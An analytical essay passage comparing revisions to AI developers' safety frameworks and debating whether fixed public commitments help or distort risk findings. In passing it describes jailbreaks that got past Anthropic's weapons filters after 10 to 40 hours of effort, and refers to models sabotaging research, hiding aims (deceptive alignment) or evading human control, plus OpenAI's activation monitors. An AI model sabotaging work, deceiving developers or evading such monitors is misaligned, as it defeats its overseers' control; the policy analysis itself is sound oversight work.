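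In a less noticeable change, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That promise would have required Anthropic to have ASL-4 tests ready when it reached ASL-3. The change came on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the new promise is much weaker than the old one.

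On 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees under a foreign government's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

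Anthropic gave two reasons. The danger at its ASL-3 weapons threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. At its threshold for AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

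Anthropic could have made both arguments when it revised the standard in October 2024, and it cited no new finding. The first argument is also incomplete, because one employee who stole the weights could publish them and give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic did provide a marked comparison, so critics can identify exactly what changed. But the comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic would have met the old standard on 22 May, and knowing that would most help settle whether the change was a retreat.

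### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

OpenAI's second version contains perhaps the clearest case of learning in the three histories. The first version tested safeguards by running the usual capability tests with the safeguards on. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on such a test, but its score reveals little about what happens when a determined user gets around the refusals. In the change log of *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two texts that is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, agreed that the old method was inadequate. Anyone could check the error OpenAI had identified, and correcting it meant more work for the company.

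OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category is harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported that the company's recent models had already reached Medium in this category, and the first framework did not allow OpenAI to release a model above Medium. OpenAI therefore dropped the category when its models were one level away from exceeding the limit. The limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could still have released a model that reached High without them, but only by showing that its safeguards worked.

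OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same document that introduced the criteria persuasion failed to meet, so those criteria aren't independent evidence for the change. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's announcement, credits its own testing and outside experts in general terms, without saying what they had shown about persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worried about risks losing priority just as models were "inching up" on them. It also cites an unnamed safety researcher who thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. That doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, but the evidence evidently wasn't strong enough to make companies leave persuasion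 out.

OpenAI also introduced the clause that lets it lower its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model. The writer Gary Marcus, quoted by Goldman and Kahn, concluded that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". The timing favours OpenAI, which wrote the clause before any of its models had reached High and so could not have known which release would benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clause because OpenAI might then find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

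The change log lists twelve changes but omits two others that a marked comparison would have shown. The first framework promised that qualified third parties would audit OpenAI's results, whereas the second provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The first also promised to test versions of a model that had been fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse, but the second mentions fine-tuning mainly as something to try if OpenAI is going to release the weights. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed this and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the framework at all.

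OpenAI also tightened its framework substantially. The first version had one sentence on misaligned models, which pursue aims that their developers did not intend. The second requires safeguards against them before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. OpenAI also separated AI self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy and gave it its own thresholds. It loosened its treatment of nuclear and radiological dangers, moving them to a list of research topics because it could not fully study them without classified information.

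### Anthropic's small updates in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with company plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that one careful developer can't keep the overall risk low. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out that its models had reached the AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", so the old commitment was close to constraining the company.

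The smaller updates that followed show that a few words can change how demanding a rule is. Version 3.0 had defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 settled on twice the progress. This is harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year that brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two such gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic called the update mostly a clarification, but it chose the less demanding of the two readings.

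Version 3.4 changed the comparison again. Let g be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, g₀ the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and g* the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Version 3.1 required

g ≥ 2g₀,

whereas version 3.4 requires

g ≥ 2 × max(g₀, g*).

Suppose that the fastest past rate was 1, that progress without AI would now have slowed to 0.6, and that AI has raised it to 1.3. That is more than twice 0.6, so it would meet the rate condition in version 3.1, but not the one in version 3.4, which requires a rate of 2. Under both versions, AI research must also plausibly be a large part of the cause. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could".

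Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace may stay constant. This reason is coherent but leaves out part of the danger, because Anthropic also worries that models at this threshold could be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments. That could happen even if the overall pace stayed constant.

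*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, four months after the last revision, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded with uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. If Anthropic narrowed the wording to avoid reaching the threshold, the change failed, and the company could have relied on its assessment of the released model for longer. Without Anthropic's estimates of g₀ and g*, it is impossible to tell whether the wording of version 3.1 would have applied sooner.

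Version 3.3 is harder to classify because it raised one threshold in some respects and lowered it in others. Under version 3.1, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording raises the bar by requiring a model to replace expertise that only a few hundred leading specialists have. However, it also lowers the bar by assuming a well-resourced team and counting weapons whose effects would be only comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic said that the new threshold more closely tracks the threat it cares about, and the mixed changes may suggest that it was not simply seeking a convenient result.

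The other changes in version 3.4 mostly made Anthropic's obligations easier to meet. It now has to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see them. Each report may also describe the company as it was on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic cited its staff growth and the difficulty of including last-minute developments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

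These updates come closest to the steady correction that a learning routine should produce. They also gave the AI research threshold three different wordings in 134 days, making it the kind of fast-moving target that Levitt and March warned about.

### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly tightened its framework. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025).

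Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which require assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human control. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, lists dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks among the new measures. Anthropic had relaxed its own requirements on insider threats eleven months earlier.

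OpenAI had made the opposite decision about lower levels, removing Low and Medium in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that one could call the levels non-functional but argued that they had helped people compare models. Google DeepMind's new levels avoid OpenAI's objection because a model reaching one triggers a required response.

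It is less certain how much the new levels will require the company to do. The tracked and critical levels for weapons have nearly the same definition, but one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company doesn't explain the difference in practice, and its definition of the level for evading control is notably vague. Adding a requirement of this kind commits a company to little if the company also decides when the requirement applies.

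The same analysis could only presume why Google DeepMind merged two of its risk categories. It also notes that the version with this change was the first without a press release. Google DeepMind had announced version 3.0 in a blog post (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a note about the tracked levels to the same page in April 2026. Companies attract suspicion when they loosen a rule without explanation, but unexplained tightening is also a loss because other developers can't learn from whatever prompted it.

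### Changes that the texts miss

A company can learn a lot without revising its framework. In August 2026, OpenAI described new detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it processes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious alerts are false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had also isolated risky research work more strictly from the internet. None of this changed the April 2025 framework, so someone who compared only the published versions would see no sign that OpenAI had learned anything since then.

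Anthropic also changed its practice before its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy made Risk Reports a general requirement. By Anthropic's own account, a lapse it listed in 2024, the replacement of placeholder tasks, was an improvement in testing that staff made before anyone updated the text.

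A revision may change nothing in practice. Version 3.1 of the RSP stated that Anthropic was free to pause development whenever it saw fit, which had always been true. Version 3.4 required it to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, which it was already doing. More seriously, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI had ignored its promises of independent audits and of tests on fine-tuned models while they were still in force. The analysis calls the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". If that is right, the real loosening happened when OpenAI decided not to do what it had promised, at some unknown date before April 2025, and the revision only made the text match its practice.

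## The argument that public commitments distort learning

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, thinks that a promise can do harm when a company takes it seriously. He explained why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal defence of the new version published on the day Anthropic released it. He was partly criticising his own work, since he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023.

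His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can yet write commitments about future AI models that will reliably still be good ones when those models arrive.
2. Once a company publishes a commitment, people treat it as a vow, and the company finds it very hard to change.
3. When a finding about a model would force the company to do something extremely costly, the people responsible for the finding feel pressure to reach a different one.
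4. Commitments of this kind therefore lead a company to misjudge its risks and misdirect its safety work, and make it slow to correct either mistake.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can write good commitments in advance because of the "grey zone", the period after a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low and before anyone can show that it is high. This period has turned out to be long. In 2023 he imagined it would be short, so that a company could reach its threshold, announce the danger and persuade governments to act. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic added that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models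 are available before they finish.

A rule requiring a pause on entering the grey zone would apply long before most outsiders could see a reason for it. Karnofsky expects a company pausing alone at that point would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts he could specify them, because they depend on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing.

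He drew on his own experience of how hard it is to change a commitment. He had thought of the first RSP as a draft that Anthropic would keep improving, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known how people would receive it. Many saw it as a way for Anthropic to prevent itself from backing out later, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. In February 2025 he began to argue for what became version 3.0, and the change took a year.

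The pressure on findings concerned two thresholds in the old policy, one for help to state weapons programmes and one for dramatic acceleration of AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either, it would probably have had to stop or slow its development, perhaps for years. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

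Despite these objections to public commitments, Karnofsky wanted Anthropic to publish more about its risks. He expected its reports to be more honest once frank conclusions had less serious consequences.

### What version 3.0 changed

In Karnofsky's view, the old pairs of thresholds and safeguards were used to recommend what the whole world should do, to structure Anthropic's public risk assessments, and to push its staff to build safeguards. Version 3.0 separates these purposes into industry recommendations, the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, respectively.

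Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains both the recommendations and a much shorter list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The table summarises the two lists.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
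| Help with novel weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most state-backed theft |
| Opportunities for a model to commit high-stakes sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
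| Automation of research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, improve tests of the models' aims | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and misaligned models |

Anthropic expected, but did not guarantee, that it would meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage. It made no such prediction for novel weapons or automated research. It also stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would require, because it had found these lists "overly rigid". Instead, a developer would have to argue that the risk was contained, but could choose how to contain it.

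Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. When a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Karnofsky saw these promises mainly as a signal of intentions and thought they had little potential for good or harm.

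The old policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund (2026) show widening over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them whenever another developer was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were lax, but under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation.

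Anthropic and Karnofsky gave different reasons for the revision. In the policy, Anthropic stressed a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others press ahead, the least careful will set the pace. In its announcement, it also cited the ambiguity of its test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. Karnofsky thought the news about regulation was old and the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. He believed both accounts were honest and differed because people had understood the original goals differently.

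The two reasons call for different remedies, however. Anthropic could have addressed the problem of rivals by keeping a strict promise and making it conditional on what they did. To reduce the pressure on findings, it would have needed to soften the consequences even if it had no rivals.

### What ASL-3 achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence that a public framework can change a company comes from the same promises he criticised. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. Researchers developed the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to a model and what it sends back, largely because of pressure from the policy.

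Karnofsky gave more weight to the effect on coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the partners that serve Anthropic's models to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and didn't all agree on what was dangerous. The RSP gave them a goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

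Commentators disagree about how much protection this provided. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka estimated that about ten hours' effort could get any model to answer a particular forbidden question, which would hardly delay someone building a biological weapon. Others replied that his example concerned sarin, a chemical weapon that the filters didn't cover at the time. One of the people behind that jailbreak reported that a later method, which took roughly 40 hours of work, had succeeded on biological questions too, and a patch followed their report. Karnofsky was unsure whether the project deserved so much of the company's energy, and conceded in a footnote that the researchers might have found something better to do. ASL-3 is therefore good evidence that a public goal can change what a company works on, but weaker evidence that it leads the company to work on the best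 things.

Publication helped in a more straightforward way when Anthropic wrote its report on the ASL-3 safeguards for its board and the public. Staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, and Karnofsky thought this made it much easier for them to see the weaknesses and which parts of the safety case mattered most. Afterwards, when someone suggested changing the filters or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This discouraged staff from adding risk but did not forbid any particular change.

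The results for security were mixed. Anthropic's staff worked hard to limit how much data could leave the company's network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky considered this a reasonable bet but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met even without the new limits on data. If the earlier wording covered the insiders whom version 2.2 excluded, his account suggests that Anthropic would not have met the standard.

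ASL-4 seems to have had almost no useful effect. Most people understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that fast without pausing or nearly pausing. Staff no longer had the urgency they had felt under ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

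This was the thinking behind the Roadmap. Karnofsky admits it is an open question whether it will motivate people as strongly as the old promises did. He believes that most of the old pressure came from the prospect of embarrassment and annoyed managers, which the Roadmap keeps. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspirational goal will look bad enough to have the same effect. An early test came with the launch of Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably missed one of the new policy's publication duties around that time, although it also says the details mattered little for catastrophic risk.

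### How the cost of a finding changes the finding

A small example shows how the pressure could work even on an honest assessor. Let p be the assessor's credence, or degree of belief, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let H be the harm of missing a real crossing and C the cost of declaring one. Saying nothing has an expected cost of p × H, so the assessor declares a crossing when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

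Suppose H is 10. If a declaration leads only to some extra monitoring, C might be 1, and the assessor will declare at any credence above 10%. If it leads to a long pause, C might be 8, and the assessor will declare only above 80%. On the same evidence, an assessor who is 40% sure would declare in the first case but not in the second. If C were more than 10, the assessor would not declare even when certain.

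| Cost of declaring (C) | Credence needed | Average credence behind "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% |

The last column, which assumes that every credence was equally likely beforehand, shows the information outsiders lose. They hear only that the model has not crossed the threshold, but when C is 8, that statement is compatible with a large chance that it has.

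If society as a whole bore the cost C, the company would be right to demand more evidence before pausing. But much of the cost of a pause falls on the company, for instance through lost customers, so it will demand more evidence than the public would want. The example also leaves out a more familiar bias, in which the assessor comes to believe p is lower because that is convenient.

The contrast between ASL-3 and ASL-4 fits this pattern. Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" and did so while still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky felt the most pressure over the higher thresholds, where the likely consequence was a pause.

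A promise to pause can be too weak to stop a company and still strong enough to influence its findings. Karnofsky believes that no frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, so it is hard to see how the prospect of a pause alone would distort anything. The distortion may come from the harm a company would suffer by openly abandoning the promise. The company will choose the less harmful option, so if pausing would do 50 units of harm and abandoning the promise would do 8, C is 8. Anthropic in effect suffered this harm early, in February 2026, when many people accused it of breaking its word. Mowshowitz pointed out that the promise was supposed to work by provoking exactly this anger.

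### How well the premises hold

The evidence of pressure comes from insiders who were defending a change they supported. Karnofsky led the revision and, as a commenter pointed out, has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. He also wrote that he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. When a commenter challenged him, he explained that he meant psychological pressure, like the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. Insiders have therefore testified to feeling pressure, but there is no known case of a distorted finding. Such a case would be hard to recognise, even from inside, and Karnofsky's admission was not flattering to the company. His testimony deserves some weight, though less than a record of changed conclusions would.

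Later events don't show clearly whether a promise to pause discourages a company from finding that it has reached a threshold. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, nine months after it removed its pause commitment. This timing is what one would expect if the commitment had discouraged such findings, but Anthropic's models had also become much more capable by then. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical while its own promise to halt development was still in force, which might suggest that a severe consequence need not prevent a finding. But OpenAI never fully halted development and soon released the model, so the finding disrupted its work far less than a long pause would have.

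Even if the pressure was real, publication may not have caused it. An unpublished rule that required a pause would also attach a serious consequence to a finding. Anthropic's safeguards report was published but carried no such penalty for bad news about a particular change, and it seems to have improved the company's understanding. On Karnofsky's own evidence, the severity of the consequence did more harm than its visibility. Visibility still matters, because a public promise is harder to abandon than a private one.

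The claim that published commitments are hard to change also needs qualifying. While Karnofsky spent a year arguing for version 3.0, Anthropic published two smaller revisions, and four more came soon after it. Only the central promise took a year to change, which is where critics of flexible policies would most want some delay. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, without making every change hard. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's reasons are good or bad, so they have little choice but to resist changes of either kind.

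Some of the old commitments were bad for reasons that people knew at the time. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky also thought this was unachievable on short timescales, but assumed that the goal was still worth agreeing on and that people would work something out. Neither needed to see the policy in operation to learn this. Their accounts show that Anthropic wrote an unrealistic commitment, not that nobody could have written a better one.

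Williams and Freund suggest promises that require much less foresight, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a set capability level. Karnofsky's premise is most convincing for detailed commitments about safeguards for models several generations ahead. It is not a reason to avoid commitments about procedure or about safeguards a company already has.

His argument also assumes that some people at the company want to reduce risk. He says that frameworks depend on such people for most of their effect, and he never thought it realistic to design one that would improve a company where nobody valued safety. In the delegation model, this means assuming that b, the company's bias toward laxity, is small, in which case discretion works well. Outsiders who think b is large can accept everything Karnofsky says about rigid rules and still prefer them.

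### Other ways to reduce the pressure

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which would leave it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They preferred the third option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not follow.

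However, version 3.0 doesn't remove Anthropic's temptation to argue that its own models add little risk. The company can still justify going ahead partly by comparing itself with its competitors, although its board and oversight trust must then approve the Risk Report.

Williams and Freund also thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report that admits to high risk and defends the release will attract less attention. They worried about this less than others did because they had never thought a pause likely. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* and Mowshowitz both report that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

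A commenter called aysja accepted Karnofsky's description of the pressure but thought he had chosen the wrong solution. Aysja argued that if a company feels pressed to understate a risk because admitting it would harm the company, that is a reason to doubt it can govern itself, and removing the consequence leaves it free to release very dangerous models. Aysja also argued that companies should be more cautious if nobody can measure the risk well. Karnofsky replied that stricter commitments are safer only if pausing is clearly the best way to reduce risk, which he doubts. Much of the disagreement about version 3.0 is about whether pausing is the best way, and evidence about distorted findings can't resolve that.

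The example suggests some alternatives that would keep the consequence. One is to penalize the company for missing a crossing. With a penalty F, the assessor declares a crossing when p × (H + F) > C. If C is 8 and H is 10, a penalty of 70 brings the required credence back down from 80% to 10%. But this works only if somebody discovers the mistake. If outsiders would discover one missed crossing in ten, the penalty would have to be 700. Another alternative is to give the decision to an assessor who loses nothing from a pause, but who would need access to the company's evidence.

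A company could also make a pause cheaper by preparing for one. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found that the policy no longer included this promise by March 2025. Removing it may have made the remaining promise to pause more frightening. But financial preparation would not have stopped rivals from moving ahead, so it would have met only part of Karnofsky's objection.

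### Too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their main complaint was that the frameworks made companies appear to know far more than they did. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that the old RSP demanded too much of a company that knew so little.

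Their best examples concern missing qualifications. Google DeepMind described what it would do with models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it could speak only of models it had assessed as posing such risks. None of the five frameworks adequately allowed for false negatives, in which a test misses an ability the model has. Anthropic required a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat model carrying substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand them well enough.

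Collman and colleagues wanted companies to estimate the total risk from their work, including dangers they had not thought of, and the reliability of their safeguards, and to state how much risk they would accept. They pointed out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Estimates for AI would be much less certain because there is no record of comparable catastrophes. But a wide range would at least show readers how uncertain the company was, unlike a statement that a model is below a threshold.

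They also expected companies to play down their risks with or without a pause clause, because a frank estimate could discourage investors and make governments question whether the work should continue. If they are right, version 3.0 reduced C without bringing it near zero, and Karnofsky's hope for more honest reports is only partly justified. The new policy requires an overall assessment of risk but not a numerical one. If Anthropic published its value of p, readers could judge whether 40% was low enough, instead of guessing how much doubt Anthropic had when it answered "no".

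## The argument that outsiders need fixed public commitments

The case for fixed public commitments rests on how little outsiders can see. Karnofsky argues against rigid promises from inside a company, where people can see why a rule has become a bad one, but outsiders see only that the company has changed it, often when following it would have been burdensome. A company is most tempted to reinterpret a rule at such times, and outsiders can detect this only by comparing its actions with a text it published earlier. If they do detect it, the company faces consequences, and that prospect keeps it to its word.

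Kydland and Prescott explained why the temptation to break a commitment comes late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher looked for evidence that AI companies give in to it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher found that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, had predicted this in July 2024. They reasoned that the investors and suppliers of computing power behind frontier AI will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out caring mostly about safety comes under pressure to maximise profit.

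The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list can't show how often companies keep them. It also matters how much breaking a promise hurts the company.

### What keeps a company to a rule

Let K be what a company loses by following a rule. It can avoid this loss by quietly reinterpreting the rule. Outsiders will then manage to establish a breach with probability q, and the company's reputation will suffer harm R. It can also amend the rule openly and suffer harm A. A company that cares only about these costs will follow the rule if

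K < q × R and K < A.

Suppose that R is 20 and A is 8 for any published rule.

| Rule | Chance of establishing a breach (q) | Expected harm from reinterpreting (q × R) | Company follows the rule up to a cost of | Above that cost, it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 0% | 0 | 0 | ignores the rule |
| Published but vague | 15% | 3 | 3 | reinterprets the rule |
| Published and exact | 75% | 15 | 8 | amends the rule openly |
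| Published, exact and slow to change | 75% | 15 | 15 | breaks the rule |

In the last row, an amendment would take effect too late to help. The numbers are invented, but they show that publishing a vague rule achieves little. With more exact wording, the company follows the rule at higher costs, and when the cost is too high, it changes the rule openly, so outsiders at least know that the rule has changed. A delay before amendments take effect further raises the cost at which the company will still follow the rule. None of these rules would hold a company to a pause that cost it 50.

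The calculation leaves out employees who would follow a good rule anyway. It also leaves out Karnofsky's worry that the company could avoid the rule by finding that its model has not reached the threshold. A larger R also makes such a finding more attractive, unless outsiders can check it.

### People who relied on the promises

The calculation treats a broken promise as a problem of incentives. Some critics of RSP 3.0 thought that Anthropic had also wronged people. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He thought the main purpose of the old safety levels, for an outsider, was to make Anthropic keep its commitments even if this proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't.

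Someone who joined Anthropic because it promised to pause can't get those years back, and someone who encouraged others to join for that reason can't undo it. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter addressing people who had thought it wise to funnel talent to Anthropic, though that commenter was making a different complaint about the company. Nobody seems to have counted how many people made such decisions or studied how much the RSP influenced them.

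Lawmakers' reliance on the frameworks is easier to document. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Gallagher, these laws give the frameworks legal weight but let the companies decide most of their content. Legislators have less reason to write their own rules if they expect companies to write demanding ones for themselves.

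Karnofsky anticipated the complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. Anthropic had also always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, so anyone who read it carefully would have known this.

This is a good answer to anyone who thought the policy was unchangeable, but only a partial answer to others. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, so people who made decisions in early 2024 had read a much narrower exception than the one that followed that October. The warning also concerned rivals' behaviour, which matches the reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0. But Karnofsky thought the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws, which the exception didn't mention. Readers who know that a company has the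 right to amend a promise also still don't know how readily it will do so. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

People can rely on a rule that may change, but they need to know how firm it is and to hear about changes in time to adjust. Mowshowitz asked for something close to this. He put "commitment" in scare quotes throughout his review, and offered to stop if Anthropic clearly identified the commitments that it could not simply modify later, or could modify only through a slower and clearer procedure.

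He also objected to the standard that replaced the old levels, under which a developer must make a "strong argument" that it has contained a risk. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He wrote that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge itself may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He saw the danger in letting a government decide instead, since it could use a veto over releases as leverage. He concluded that the rules need to be more concrete until somebody finds a process that people can trust.

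### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's Astra is the best test so far of what a concrete rule achieves. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber ability, and its promise to halt, in April 2025, almost sixteen months before it needed them.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day and repeated the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word. Because that definition was already public, OpenAI could not have raised the threshold that week without anyone noticing.

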